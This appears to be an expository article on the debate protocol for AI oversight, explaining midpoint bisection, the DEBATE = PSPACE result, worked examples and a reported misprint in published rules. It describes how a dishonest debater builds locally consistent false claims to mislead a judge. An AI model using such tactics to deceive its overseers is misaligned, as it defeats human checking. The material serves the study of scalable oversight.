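# Debating a long computation by repeatedly naming its midpoint

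## Configurations, polynomial space and the debate game

Midpoint bisection is a protocol for settling a dispute about the result of a long computation. Two debaters argue before a judge who could not follow the whole computation. One debater states what the machine's memory held halfway through, the other names the half that contains the error, and they repeat this until a single step remains for the judge to check. The idea comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) brought it into AI safety research in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human, to get useful feedback on tasks too complicated for the human to judge directly.

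The protocol is for disputes like this one. A deterministic simulation, in which each state completely fixes the next, runs for 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need some 40,000 years to finish. Each state fits on one printed page, though. Two experts give the judge different pages, each claiming that theirs shows the final state. How anyone could come to know the final state is a serious question, but suppose for now that the experts have some way of finding it. The judge can read a page and work out what one step does to it. She cannot use a full record of the run, even if an expert offers it, because it would fill 2^100 pages.

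### Configurations and steps

The standard model of a computer in complexity theory is the Turing machine, which has a control unit with a finite number of internal states and a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A configuration is a full snapshot of the machine at one moment, consisting of its internal state, head position and tape contents. The lecture notes *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness* (Bun, 2023) give the example (q7, 3, 10010), in which the machine is in state q7, its head is on the third cell and the tape reads 10010. If the machine has the rule "in state q7, on reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state q3", one step takes it to the configuration (q3, 4, 10110).

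Two features of this definition matter later. The next configuration depends only on the current one, so nobody needs the history of a run to continue it. A step changes only one cell, the head's position and the internal state, so anyone who has two configurations can quickly check whether the second follows from the first.

Let S be the number of bits in a configuration and T the number of steps in the computation. There are at most 2^S different configurations. If a deterministic machine returns to an earlier configuration, it repeats the same steps forever. A machine that halts therefore never repeats a configuration, so T < 2^S.

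Textbooks usually state the bound as 2^O(S), where O(S) means "at most some constant times S", because they measure memory in tape cells and leave out the head position and internal state. With memory measured this way, the University of Waterloo lecture notes *Space Complexity* count configurations by multiplying the number of internal states, the number of head positions and the number of ways to fill the cells. For a machine with 5 internal states, 10 cells and two symbols, this gives 5 × 10 × 2^10, or 51,200. Only the last factor grows exponentially with the memory, so a large enough constant in the exponent accounts for the other two.

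A machine with a page of memory can run for longer than any observer could watch, even if all it does is add one to a counter until the counter overflows. A run of 2^100 steps passes through 2^100 + 1 configurations, which take at least 101 bits to tell apart, and a page of text holds tens of thousands of bits.

### The vocabulary of the theorem

Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no problems and how the time and memory needed to solve them grow with n, the length of the input. PSPACE is the class of such problems that a machine can solve with memory polynomial in n (bounded by n^2, say, or n^3), however long it runs. One example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A machine can try every setting in turn and erase its work after each, so it needs memory for only one attempt at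 a time, although the number of attempts is exponential.

The simulation is in PSPACE for the same reason. The input is the starting page and the number 2^100, which has only 101 binary digits. A machine that overwrites the current state at each step and keeps a counter never uses much more than a page of memory. But its running time is exponential in the length of the input, so the judge needs the debaters' help to check the result.

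P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers it can check in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. Every problem in P is in NP, every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is solvable in exponential time. Complexity theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but they have proved only that P is smaller than exponential time. At least one of the three later classes must therefore be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody knows which. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, a judge could in principle solve every problem in PSPACE alone.

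A nondeterministic machine may have several allowed next steps, and it accepts its input if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Bun's example has a second rule for the same situation, which lets the machine go from (q7, 3, 10010) to (q4, 2, 10010) by writing 0 and moving left. Such a machine can decide satisfiability by guessing a setting of the variables and checking it.

An oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses one to represent human judgement. In its example, a review of the research on caffeine and learning, the oracle answers whether a given study has a clear methodological flaw. The machine that queries the oracle gets a yes or a no, without reasons.

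A polynomial-time judge is one whose work grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. Such a judge can, for example, test whether a number is prime. In their theoretical treatment, Irving and his co-authors replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm called H. H makes no mistakes but has limited computing power, while the debaters may have any amount.

### The debate game

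In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. A human judge might be instructed to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

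"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They never discuss most of what matters to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. Each debater makes the point that most damages the other's case, so the debate follows one line through the tree of possible arguments and stays short even when the tree is enormous. Whether that line is good evidence about the whole tree depends on the debaters' skill. A novice can count the score at the end of a game of Go and learn who won, but the result shows which side had the better position only if both players were strong.

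The proposal rests on the three authors' central claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They regard whether this holds in any real setting as an empirical question, but when H is the judge, it can be answered mathematically.

### What optimal play means

Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question q is "yes", and Bob argues that it is "no". The judge H outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Without a debate, the judge computes H(q) and can decide the questions in P. If Alice may make one statement x, she can win when some x gives H(q, x) = 1. The judge can then decide the questions in NP, with x as the evidence.

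Now let Bob reply with a statement y. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where ∃ stands for "there exists" and ∀ for "for all". In words: there is a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, the judge rules for Alice. The vacation question shows what the reply adds. Suppose the judge can only compare two destinations at a time. Alice wins if there is a destination x such that no y beats it, so she has to name the best destination in the world, and the judge has compared just one pair.

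Each further turn adds a quantifier, giving formulas such as ∃x0 ∀x1 ∃x2, in which Alice chooses the values of the ∃ variables and Bob those of the ∀ variables. A fixed number of turns corresponds to a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE.

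Bob has a winning strategy in the two-move game when for every x there is a y with H(q, x, y) = 0. This is the negation of Alice's condition, since negation turns "there exists" into "for all" and vice versa. The same holds for any number of turns, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out when they set up their own version of the game in *Debate is efficient with your time*. So on every question exactly one debater has a winning strategy, and optimal play means that this debater uses it. A judge H solves a problem if the debater with the winning strategy is always on the side of the truth.

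This guarantee is strong in that the strategy works against every opponent, so the honest debater need not know in advance how the other will cheat. Not all later protocols have this property. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) contrasts its own protocol, in which honest play is a dominant strategy, with an earlier one that guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy can be beaten by some strategy, possibly a different one in each case. The guarantee here is weak in another respect, because there may be a winning strategy that no debater can compute.

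### Theorem 1 and the sketch that follows it

Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper states that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements solves the problem. Conversely, any problem that such debates solve is in PSPACE. As with satisfiability, a machine can go through all possible debates one at a time, erasing each before it starts the next, and so use only polynomial space to work out who wins under optimal play. Together, these two results give the paper's slogan, DEBATE = PSPACE.

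The proof of Theorem 1 is two sentences long, and most of it is a citation to a theorem in Michael Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation. By that theorem, a polynomial-time procedure can turn any question in PSPACE into a quantified Boolean formula that is true exactly when the answer is "yes". Such a formula is either true or false, and each of its variables is bound by "there exists" or "for all". The debaters take turns choosing values for the variables, and the judge evaluates the formula at the end. Bun's example, ∃x ∀y ∃z (x or y) and z, is true because the first debater can set x to true and then, whatever the second debater does with y, set z to true.

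This proof is complete, but it gives little idea of what the debaters would say to each other about a simulation. The paper then gives examples, the first of which is counting the primes below some large number. Suppose the number is 16. There are six primes below it (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. She must also say how many lie below 8, and she correctly answers four. That commits her to three primes from 8 to 15, where there are only two, so Bob chooses that range. She then correctly says that there are five primes below 12, which commits her to two among 12, 13, 14 and 15. Bob chooses this range, and she correctly says that there are six below 14, so she must claim that either 14 or 15 is prime. She picks 15. The judge, who has done some subtraction along the way, now has to check only this number, which is 3 × 5. For primes below 2^n, the same procedure takes n splits,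 although there are 2^n numbers to count over.

The second example is a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps. The paper describes midpoint bisection for it in one sentence: Alice gives the state at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about one step. A footnote adds that this works only for deterministic simulation. The game was already known to complexity theorists. Leonid Levin's lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) describe it without mentioning AI: player A declares the result of a computation with k units of memory and 2^k steps, player B asks for the memory state in the middle, and a binary search of k steps exposes the lie. The simulation with 2^100 steps would therefore take 100 rounds.

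## The protocol move by move

Irving and colleagues described the simulation game in one sentence, which conveys the idea but doesn't give enough detail for two people to play. They would also need to know who moves first in each round, which earlier statements remain binding, what to do with an odd number of steps, and exactly what the judge checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote out the moves in an appendix to their 2023 paper.

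In their version the debaters always argue about an interval claim, which is the statement that the machine, started in configuration u, is in configuration v after t steps. Write this as (u, v, t). Alice, Bob and the judge all know the machine's rules, its starting configuration and the number of steps T, which is a power of two. With one correction to step 4, the rules are these:

1. Alice opens with the interval claim (u, v, T), where u is the starting configuration and v is the configuration in which she says the machine ends.
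2. If the current claim covers a single step, the debaters stop and the judge goes to step 5. Otherwise Alice names a midpoint, a configuration w that she says the machine reaches t/2 steps after u.
3. Alice now stands behind two shorter claims, (u, w, t/2) and (w, v, t/2). Bob picks the one he says is false.
4. The claim that Bob picked becomes the current claim. If he picked the first half, w replaces v as the end of the interval. If he picked the second half, w replaces u as its start. The players go back to step 2.
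5. The judge works out which configuration follows u and compares it with v. If the two are the same, Alice wins. If they differ, Bob wins.

In each round, Alice has to name w before she knows which half Bob will pick. If Bob had already committed to the first half, she could name the true midpoint and would then have only a true claim to defend.

Alice is also bound by her earlier statements. Each end of the current interval is either the undisputed starting configuration or something she has already claimed, so she cannot change an endpoint to make the shorter claim true when Bob narrows the dispute. In the simulation with 2^100 steps, she first names the page for step 2^99. If Bob disputes the second half, that page becomes the start of the new interval, and she has to name the page for step 2^99 + 2^98, three quarters of the way through the run.

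Bob sends one bit per round and never names a configuration, so the game tests only Alice's answer. If she loses, the judge knows that her final state is wrong, but not whether the state Bob has in mind is right. For a yes-or-no question this makes no difference, because if "yes" is wrong then "no" is right. In the dispute between two experts with different pages, the judge could ask about the final page one bit at a time ("is the 300th bit a 1?"), or have the experts swap roles so that the second must defend his page too.

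The judge's last check is to apply the machine's rule to a single step. Suppose Alice claims that the Turing machine in Bun's example goes from (q7, 3, 10010) to (q3, 4, 10111) in one step. The judge applies the rule and gets (q3, 4, 10110). Alice has the fifth cell wrong, so Bob wins. In the setting of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the machine may also query an oracle. If the disputed step is a query, the judge queries the oracle herself.

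### Making a computation fit the rules

A computation of 11 steps has no step at its exact midpoint. The usual fix is to round T up to the next power of two, here 16, which adds less than one round to the debate. Splitting 11 into 5 and 6 would also work, but the players would have to keep track of unequal halves.

Rounding the number of steps up to a power of two can add steps after the machine has halted, so the players agree that a halted machine stays in the same configuration. A machine that halts at step 11 is then in the same configuration at step 16, and an interval claim about step 14 is either true or false. If a simulation never halts and the question is about its state after 1,000 steps, the players can add a step counter to each page and agree that a step changes nothing once the counter shows 1,000. They can then debate a run of 1,024 steps.

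Alice wants to claim that the machine accepts its input, but an interval claim needs a specific end configuration, and a machine could halt in its accepting state with many different strings left on the tape. The course notes *14.3. Nondeterministic Space and Savitch's Theorem* solve this by modifying the machine. When it is about to accept, it writes a blank in every cell, moves its head to the left end of the tape, enters one particular accepting state and stays there forever. The machine then has exactly one accepting end configuration, known in advance, so "the machine accepts" becomes a single interval claim from the starting configuration to that one. If the machine rejects, it never reaches that configuration, so the claim is false. Alternatively, Alice could name the whole end configuration in her opening move, and the judge could check that its internal state is an accepting one.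 In the appendix by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice claims that the machine outputs 1, but the end configuration is not specified, so a reader has to supply one of these conventions.

For most questions in PSPACE, T is not given in advance. The players only need a number of steps by which the machine must have halted, and the bound T < 2^S gives them one, so they can debate a run of 2^S steps in S rounds. The judge only has to be able to compute S, which is easy for a bound such as n^2.

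The interval claims above concern exactly t steps. Some texts use "at most t steps" instead, including the lecture slides *CS332 Lec23* (2026) in a proof of Savitch's theorem. There the last check succeeds if the two configurations are equal or if one leads to the other in a single step. Under this convention a halted machine needs no special treatment, since a claim about at most 16 steps also covers a run of 11. The two conventions give the same answer about whether a machine accepts, because a machine that reaches the accepting configuration never leaves it. They can differ about what state a machine is in at a particular moment, because it may pass through a state early and then leave it.

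### A debate over sixteen steps

A machine small enough to follow by hand shows all of this at work. Its configuration is a number from 0 to 16. In each step it multiplies the number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 17, so x becomes 3x + 1 mod 17. It starts at 0 and runs for T = 16 steps. The full run, from step 0 to step 16, is

0, 1, 4, 13, 6, 2, 7, 5, 16, 15, 12, 3, 10, 14, 9, 11, 0.

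The true result is therefore 0. Alice claims that it is 5. The run does pass through 5, at step 7, so Alice would be right if the claim were about "at most 16 steps". The judge does not have the list. She sees only what the debaters tell her and can do one step of arithmetic.

| Round | Claim in dispute | Alice's midpoint | True state there | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 0 to 5, steps 0 to 16 | 16 at step 8 | 16 | second half |
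| 2 | from 16 to 5, steps 8 to 16 | 13 at step 12 | 10 | first half |
| 3 | from 16 to 13, steps 8 to 12 | 12 at step 10 | 12 | second half |
| 4 | from 12 to 13, steps 10 to 12 | 4 at step 11 | 3 | first half |

The remaining claim is that 12 becomes 4 in one step. The judge computes 3 · 12 + 1 = 37, which is 3 more than 34. The next state is therefore 3, not 4, so Bob wins.

Alice's first midpoint is correct, because the machine is at 16 after eight steps. Her error is therefore in the second half, where her claim requires 16 to become 5 in eight steps, but it actually becomes 0. Bob has run the machine himself, so he can check each midpoint against his own record. If the midpoint is correct, he disputes the half after it, and if it is wrong, he disputes the half before it.

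In round two, she can name any of 17 numbers as the state at step 12. If she names 10, the true state, the first half of her claim is true and the second half is false. If she names 13, the first half is false but the second half is true, since 13 becomes 6, then 2, then 7, then 5. Any of the other 15 numbers makes both halves false. No number makes both halves true, and the general proof that the protocol works depends on this fact.

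She can find 13 because each step of this machine can be reversed. Multiplying by 6 undoes multiplying by 3, since 3 · 6 = 18, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17. To go back a step from y she computes 6(y − 1) mod 17, and four such steps take her from 5 to 7, 2, 6 and 13. In round four she works backwards again and names 4, the only number that leads to 13 in one step. Both times she produces a stretch of the computation that would pass any check, and she hopes Bob will choose to check it.

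Suppose he does. In round two Bob picks the second half by mistake, and the claim in dispute is now that 13 becomes 5 in four steps. This is true, so Alice can be honest from here on. She names 2 at step 14. If Bob disputes the first half of what remains, she names 6 at step 13, and if he disputes the second half, she names 7 at step 15. The judge ends up checking one of four steps:

- 13 to 6, where 3 · 13 + 1 = 40, which leaves remainder 6
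- 6 to 2, where 3 · 6 + 1 = 19, which leaves remainder 2
- 2 to 7, where 3 · 2 + 1 = 7
- 7 to 5, where 3 · 7 + 1 = 22, which leaves remainder 5

All four transitions are correct, so the judge cannot detect the error and Alice wins with a false answer. At steps 12 to 16 the machine was really in states 10, 14, 9, 11 and 0, and Alice's version has the wrong state at every one of these steps. Bob cannot go back to the other half.

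If Bob tossed a coin in every round, he would beat this Alice only by guessing right four times in a row, a 1 in 16 chance. Over 100 rounds, his chance would be 1 in 2^100. The reliability of the judge's verdict therefore depends on how well Bob knows where the error is.

If Alice instead claims the true result, 0, and gives the true midpoints, the judge ends at one of the 16 real steps of the run and finds it correct, whatever Bob picks.

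### A misprint in the published rules

Bob lost the second version of the debate because he steered it into a true claim. Under the rules Brown-Cohen and colleagues printed in November 2023, he loses this way even when he makes no mistake. In their notation, z_k and z'_k are the ends of the interval in round k, and a_k is Alice's midpoint. Bob sends the bit 1 if Alice is lying about the stretch from z_k to a_k, and 0 if she is lying about the stretch from a_k to z'_k. The line that sets up the next round mistakenly swaps these two cases.

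| Bob's bit | Stretch he calls false | Next interval as printed | Next interval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z_k to a_k | a_k to z'_k | z_k to a_k |
| 0 | a_k to z'_k | z_k to a_k | a_k to z'_k |

If the players follow the protocol as printed, the debate about the 16 steps is decided after one round. Alice names 16 as the value at step 8. Bob correctly sends 0 because the second half is false, but the debate then moves to the first half, where 0 does become 16 in eight steps. Alice can answer truthfully from there and wins with her false answer of 5.

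Swapping either the two cases or the meanings of the bits fixes the rule. Bob could also win under the printed rule if he knew about the misprint and sent the opposite bit each time. The misprint doesn't affect the theorem that the protocol supports. In the main text, Bob chooses the half on which the protocol continues, and the proof works only if the debate stays inside a half that contains an error. The slides for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) also have Bob ask for the middle state of the half he chooses.

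The conference version, published in the ICML proceedings in July 2024, repeats the misprint. In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the same protocol with the same two cases reversed. As of January 2026, the preprint had not been revised. The team checked one of their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but that proof concerns a different protocol, for computations with random steps.

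For the last check, the judge has to compare the two ends of the last interval, regardless of who supplied them or when. The printed rules instead have the judge test whether the "final two configurations output by A" form one step of the machine. In the worked example they do, because Alice's last two statements were 12 and 4. But if Bob had picked the second half in round four, the disputed step would have run from 4 to 13, and Alice named 13 in round two. If Bob picks the first half every time, the disputed step begins at the starting configuration, which Alice never names as a midpoint.

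### The same halving applied to a sum

The prime-counting debate in the paper by Irving and colleagues is midpoint bisection on a machine that counts primes, although Alice names numbers of primes instead of machine states. Let a configuration be a pair (k, c), meaning that the machine has tested all the numbers below k and found c primes. One step tests k, adds 1 to c if k is prime, and moves on to k + 1. In the earlier example, Alice's claim of seven primes below 16 is the interval claim that (0, 0) becomes (16, 7) in 16 steps. When she says there are four primes below 8, she names the midpoint (8, 4). The dispute ended on the step from (15, 6) to (16, 7), which the judge rejected because 15 is not prime.

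In that debate Alice told the truth until the last round, but she can also make her error early, as she did with the number 13 in the other game. Suppose she again claims seven primes below 16 but says that five of them are below 8, where there are really four. This leaves two for the range from 8 to 15, which is correct (11 and 13), so Bob has to dispute the lower range. She truthfully says that two primes are below 4. She is then claiming three among 4, 5, 6 and 7, where there are two, and Bob disputes this range. She says that three primes are below 6, which is also true, but this leaves her claiming that 6 and 7 are both prime. In the last round she has to say that 6 is prime, Bob disputes it, and the judge finds that 6 = 2 × 3.

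In a sum like a count of primes, whether 6 is prime doesn't depend on how many primes came before it. The judge can therefore forget the running count and keep only the claim that a certain range contains a certain number of primes. The debaters could even split the numbers another way, such as into odd and even, and the halving would still work. But the steps of a simulation have to stay in order, because each one starts from the state the last one produced.

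The judge can also reject some false counts before the end. A range can't contain a negative number of primes or more primes than numbers, so if Alice claims twenty primes below 16, she loses at once. If her total is too high by two, she may overcount each half by one, and then Bob can win by disputing either half.

The saving depends on the size of the numbers. For primes below 2^100, the fastest exact method that Irving and his co-authors cite takes roughly 2^50 steps, or about 10^15. The judge does around 100 subtractions and then tests one number of at most 100 binary digits for primality. If she could not test that number herself, the debaters could keep halving inside the primality test, which is a computation with its own configurations, until they reached a step small enough for her to check.

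## Why the honest debater wins, and what a dispute costs

In the debate over sixteen steps, Bob could beat the false answer 5 whatever midpoints Alice named, as long as he kept picking a false half. The same is true of any deterministic machine and any number of steps. To state this exactly, write f(u) for the configuration that follows u, and f^t(u) for the configuration t steps after u. The interval claim (u, v, t) is then the equation f^t(u) = v. For every t that is a power of two, the result to prove is this:

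If (u, v, t) is true, Alice has a winning strategy in the debate about it. If it is false, Bob has one.

### The proof

The proof is by induction on the length of the interval. It proves the result directly for intervals of one step, then shows that if the result holds for a given length, it also holds for twice that length.

When t = 1, the players have no moves left. The judge computes f(u) and compares it with v, so Alice wins if the claim is true and Bob wins if it is false.

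Now take a longer interval, and assume that the result holds for intervals half as long.

Suppose the claim is true, and Alice names the true midpoint, w = f^(t/2)(u). The claim about the first half, (u, w, t/2), is true by her choice of w. The claim about the second half, (w, v, t/2), is also true, because a configuration determines what the machine does next. Running the machine for t/2 steps from w therefore finishes the run from u, which ends at v. Bob has to pick one of these two true claims, and by assumption Alice can win the debate about either.

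Suppose instead that the claim is false. Then at least one half is false for every w Alice could name. If both halves were true, the machine would get from u to w in t/2 steps and from w to v in another t/2, so it would get from u to v in t steps and the claim would be true. Bob picks a false half, and by assumption he can win from there.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the same two cases, using the standard terms from complexity theory. Completeness means that an honest Alice wins when the answer is "yes", and soundness means that an honest Bob wins when it is "no". Alice can prepare her honest strategy before the debate starts, since she only looks up the machine's state at the step in question, but Bob has to respond to what she says.

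Sometimes both halves are false, as they would have been for 15 of the 17 midpoints Alice could have named in round two of the sixteen-step debate. Bob can then win from either half, so even a careless opponent cannot pick wrongly in that round. Alice can always avoid this by naming the machine's real state, which makes the first half true and the second half false. If she does so in every round, the only false step in her account is the last one, from step T − 1 to step T, and Bob reaches it only by picking the second half every time.

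### Where the proof uses determinism

Bob needs to tell which half is false. In the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, he runs the machine for t/2 steps from each of u and w, and sees which run ends in the wrong place. If the machine is deterministic and he has a record of its run, he can use the simpler rule from the sixteen-step debate, and dispute the second half if the midpoint is correct and the first half if it is wrong.

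With this rule, the left end of the disputed interval is always the machine's real state at that step, and the right end is always wrong. This holds at the start because nobody disputes the starting configuration and Alice's final configuration is wrong. It holds after each round because a correct w becomes the new left end and an incorrect w becomes the new right end. When one step is left, the judge therefore has a real state u and a v that is not f(u), so she rules for Bob. In the sixteen-step debate, the left ends were 0, 16, 16, 12 and 12, all real states, and the right ends were 5, 5, 13, 13 and 4, all wrong.

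The rule makes sense only if there is a single real state at each step, which is not the case for a nondeterministic machine. The induction still works if (u, v, t) means that the machine *can* get from u to v in t steps. Alice can defend a true claim by naming a state halfway along some path from u to v, and no midpoint makes both halves of a false claim true. But if Alice wins, she has shown only that v is one of the states the machine could end in. Bob's task is also harder, because he can be sure that a half is false only by ruling out every path.

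### From the game to PSPACE

A machine that decides a problem in PSPACE has configurations of S bits, where S is polynomial in the length of the input, and it halts within 2^S steps. A debate about its run therefore takes at most S rounds. In each round, Alice names an S-bit configuration and Bob replies with one bit. The exchange is about S^2 bits long, so the judge can read it and check one step of the machine in polynomial time. This proves, without quantified Boolean formulas, the first half of the theorem by Irving and colleagues, that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE.

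The other half is a limit on debate: no debate with a polynomial-time judge, whatever its rules, can solve a problem outside PSPACE. Suppose a debate has m statements of at most p bits each, where m and p are polynomial in the length of the question, and a judge H. The following procedure, which calls itself, works out who wins under optimal play from any point in the debate. Given the statements so far:

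1. If the debate is complete, run H on it and return the verdict, 1 for Alice or 0 for Bob.
2. If Alice speaks next, try each statement she could make, and call the procedure on the debate with that statement added. Return 1 as soon as one call returns 1. If none does, return 0.
3. If Bob speaks next, try each of his statements in the same way. Return 0 as soon as one call returns 0. If none does, return 1.

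The procedure returns 1 on the empty debate exactly when Alice has a winning strategy. It follows one line of argument to the end before backing up to try the next, so it stores only one partial debate at a time, which takes at most m × p bits. The partial debate also records the procedure's place, because the procedure can read the latest statement as a binary number and add 1 to get the next one to try. The only other memory it needs is what H uses, which is polynomial because H runs in polynomial time and can reach at most one new memory cell per step.

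The procedure saves memory but not time. A midpoint debate with 60 rounds and configurations of 1,000 bits contains 60,060 bits of moves, so the procedure needs little more than 60,000 bits of memory to evaluate it. But it may have to go through as many as 2^60,060 complete debates.

Complexity theorists knew this equality long before anyone applied it to AI. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) showed that Turing machines that switch between "there exists" choices and "for all" choices, given polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. It describes such a machine as a process that starts a new process for each possible next step and waits for the answers. At an existential step it accepts if any of the new processes accepts, and at a universal step only if all of them do. Under this definition, one rejection at a universal step decides the result even if the other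 processes are still running, which is the shortcut in step 3 of the procedure above. The textbook draft *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) also uses a recursive procedure to show that polynomial space is enough to simulate these machines, and uses quantified Boolean formulas to prove the converse.

The procedure is itself a deterministic machine with polynomial memory, so two debaters could argue about its run by midpoint bisection. Any debate with a polynomial-time judge, including one about where to go on vacation, therefore has an equivalent in which Alice only names memory states and Bob only picks halves. The equivalent is much longer. For the debate of 60,060 bits, it would take a little over 60,000 rounds with statements of a little over 60,000 bits, or around 3.6 billion bits in all. Chandra and colleagues state more generally that alternating time and deterministic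 memory are equivalent "to within a squaring of the resource bound".

### Rounds, bits and the judge's time

A midpoint debate takes log₂ T rounds. For a machine that runs for T = 2^60 steps with configurations of S = 1,000 bits, Alice names 60 configurations, or 60,000 bits (about 7.5 kilobytes), and Bob sends 60 bits. A full record of the run would take up about 144 billion gigabytes. Doubling the number of steps adds one round to the debate, while doubling the length of a configuration doubles the length of every statement Alice makes.

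Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge's time is O(S log T). She reads log T configurations of S bits, simulates one step, and queries the oracle at most once. If the oracle stands for human judgement, a dispute about a computation with billions of human judgements in it costs a single one. (The debaters have far more work to do than the judge.)

They cite the best known protocol with only one prover, by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum, in which a single untrusted party tries to convince a verifier who can ask random questions. The verifier's time grows with S^2, multiplied by some fixed power of log T, and in 2023 it was an open question whether S^2 could be reduced to S. The protocol is also complicated, and it doesn't work if the machine uses an oracle. Midpoint bisection takes the judge less time, is simpler, and works with oracles, because Bob looks for the error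 and leads her to it. A verifier facing a single prover has to design questions that would catch a lie wherever it was.

The debate can stop before the interval shrinks to one step. If the judge can simulate a million steps (about 2^20) herself, the players can stop after 40 rounds instead of 60, and she can run the machine over the interval that remains.

A judge who can look things up in the transcript needs to read only Bob's 60 bits and the two configurations at the ends of the last interval, so she can skip at least 58 of Alice's 60 midpoints. The left end is the midpoint from the latest round in which Bob picked the second half, and the right end is the midpoint from the latest round in which he picked the first half. If he never picked one of the halves, the matching end is still the one from the opening claim. Under the published rules, she also checks that every string Alice names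 is a valid configuration, but the proof doesn't depend on this check. A string that is not a configuration can't be the machine's real state, so Bob can treat it like any other wrong midpoint and pick the half that ends there.

### A judge who can follow only a few statements

Irving and colleagues worried that people might not be able to follow a long debate even if they could check each step. They imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only a sliding window of three at a time. In theory, they wrote, debate can still solve every problem in PSPACE with such a judge if the statements are of polynomial length. But they thought windowed judging "feels less natural" and might make human judges weaker or more prone to error.

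Midpoint bisection works for a judge with little memory, because only the current interval claim is ever in dispute. She stores the configurations at its two ends and the number of halvings left. When Alice names a midpoint, the judge stores that too, and when Bob picks a half, she erases the end that the midpoint replaces. If each configuration takes 1,000 bits, she never stores more than about 3,000 bits, however many rounds the debate lasts.

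Those notes can contain information that a window on the last three statements has lost. If Bob picks the first half every time, the left end of the interval never changes, so it drops out of the window long before the final check. Bob can fix this by writing out the half he disputes in full, with both ends and the number of steps, instead of sending one bit. The transcript then alternates between claims and midpoints, and any three consecutive statements that start and end with a claim contain everything the judge needs to check that Bob copied one of the two halves correctly. If he didn't, he loses. The last claim contains the whole final step. Bob's statements grow from one bit to about 2,000, which makes the debate three times as long.

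With this change, a different judge could check each window, since no judge needs to know what happened earlier. A judge with a short memory can therefore still judge a debate about machine states. Errors are still possible in principle, but checking a window only means comparing strings, which a simple program can do, and only the last step requires understanding.

### Splitting into more than two parts

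Sixty rounds may be too many if each reply takes a long time. Alice can shorten the debate by naming more than one state at a time. If the players divide each interval into k equal parts, she names the k − 1 states at the inner boundaries, and Bob picks one of the k parts. The proof hardly changes. If the claim is true, naming the real states makes every part true. If it is false, at least one part must be false, because k true parts would together imply the claim.

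The debate now takes log_k T rounds, and Alice sends (k − 1) · S · log_k T bits. For T = 2^60 and S = 1,000:

| Parts per round (k) | Rounds | Configurations Alice names | Bits from Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 90 | 90,000 |
| 16 | 15 | 225 | 225,000 |
| 1,024 | 6 | 6,138 | 6,138,000 |
| 2^30 | 2 | about 2.1 billion | about 2.1 trillion |

Bob sends 60 bits in every case, because picking one of k parts takes log k bits and he does it log_k T times. At k = 2^60 the debate would take one round, in which Alice hands over the complete record of the run.

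Halving requires the fewest bits, but with four parts instead of two, Alice sends only 50% more bits and the number of rounds drops by half. Going from 16 parts to 1,024 saves nine more rounds but makes Alice's statements 27 times as long in total. So halving is best when reading is the bottleneck, and a moderately larger k is better when the players spend most of their time waiting for each other. If the judge can look up single statements, she can skip some of the extra text, since she needs only the two ends of the part that Bob picks.

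*Alternating Automatic Register Machines* (2021) uses the same game, with players called Anke and Boris, for computations that use logarithmic memory and take n^c steps on an input of length n. Anke divides the run into √n blocks and writes down the configurations at each block's start and end. Boris may then pick a block for Anke to divide in the same way in the next round. Because she writes each boundary twice, he can also object that one block ends in a different configuration from the one in which the next begins. Each round divides the number of steps by √n, so 2c rounds bring it down to one.

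### When a fixed number of rounds is enough

In Anke and Boris's game, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the input's length n. If a run takes n^c steps and each round divides the disputed stretch into n^a parts, the debate ends after about c/a rounds. This is the idea behind Nepomnjaščii's theorem, a classical result on machines that run in polynomial time with sublinear memory (memory that grows more slowly than the input). Complexity theorists state the theorem in terms of alternations, the switches between "there exists" and "for all", and each round of a debate contributes one move of each kind.

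Pollett and Miles (2008), in *Alternating Hierarchies for Time-Space Tradeoffs*, prove a version with exact exponents. Suppose a possibly nondeterministic machine uses n^ε memory, for some ε below 1, and runs for n^(r(1−ε)) steps. Then r rounds are enough, with statements of length O(n) from Alice and O(log n) from Bob, followed by a linear-time check. Their proof is the splitting argument above. A configuration takes about n^ε bits, so Alice can fit n^(1−ε) of them into a statement about as long as the input. Each round then divides the number of steps by n^(1−ε), so one step is left after r rounds.

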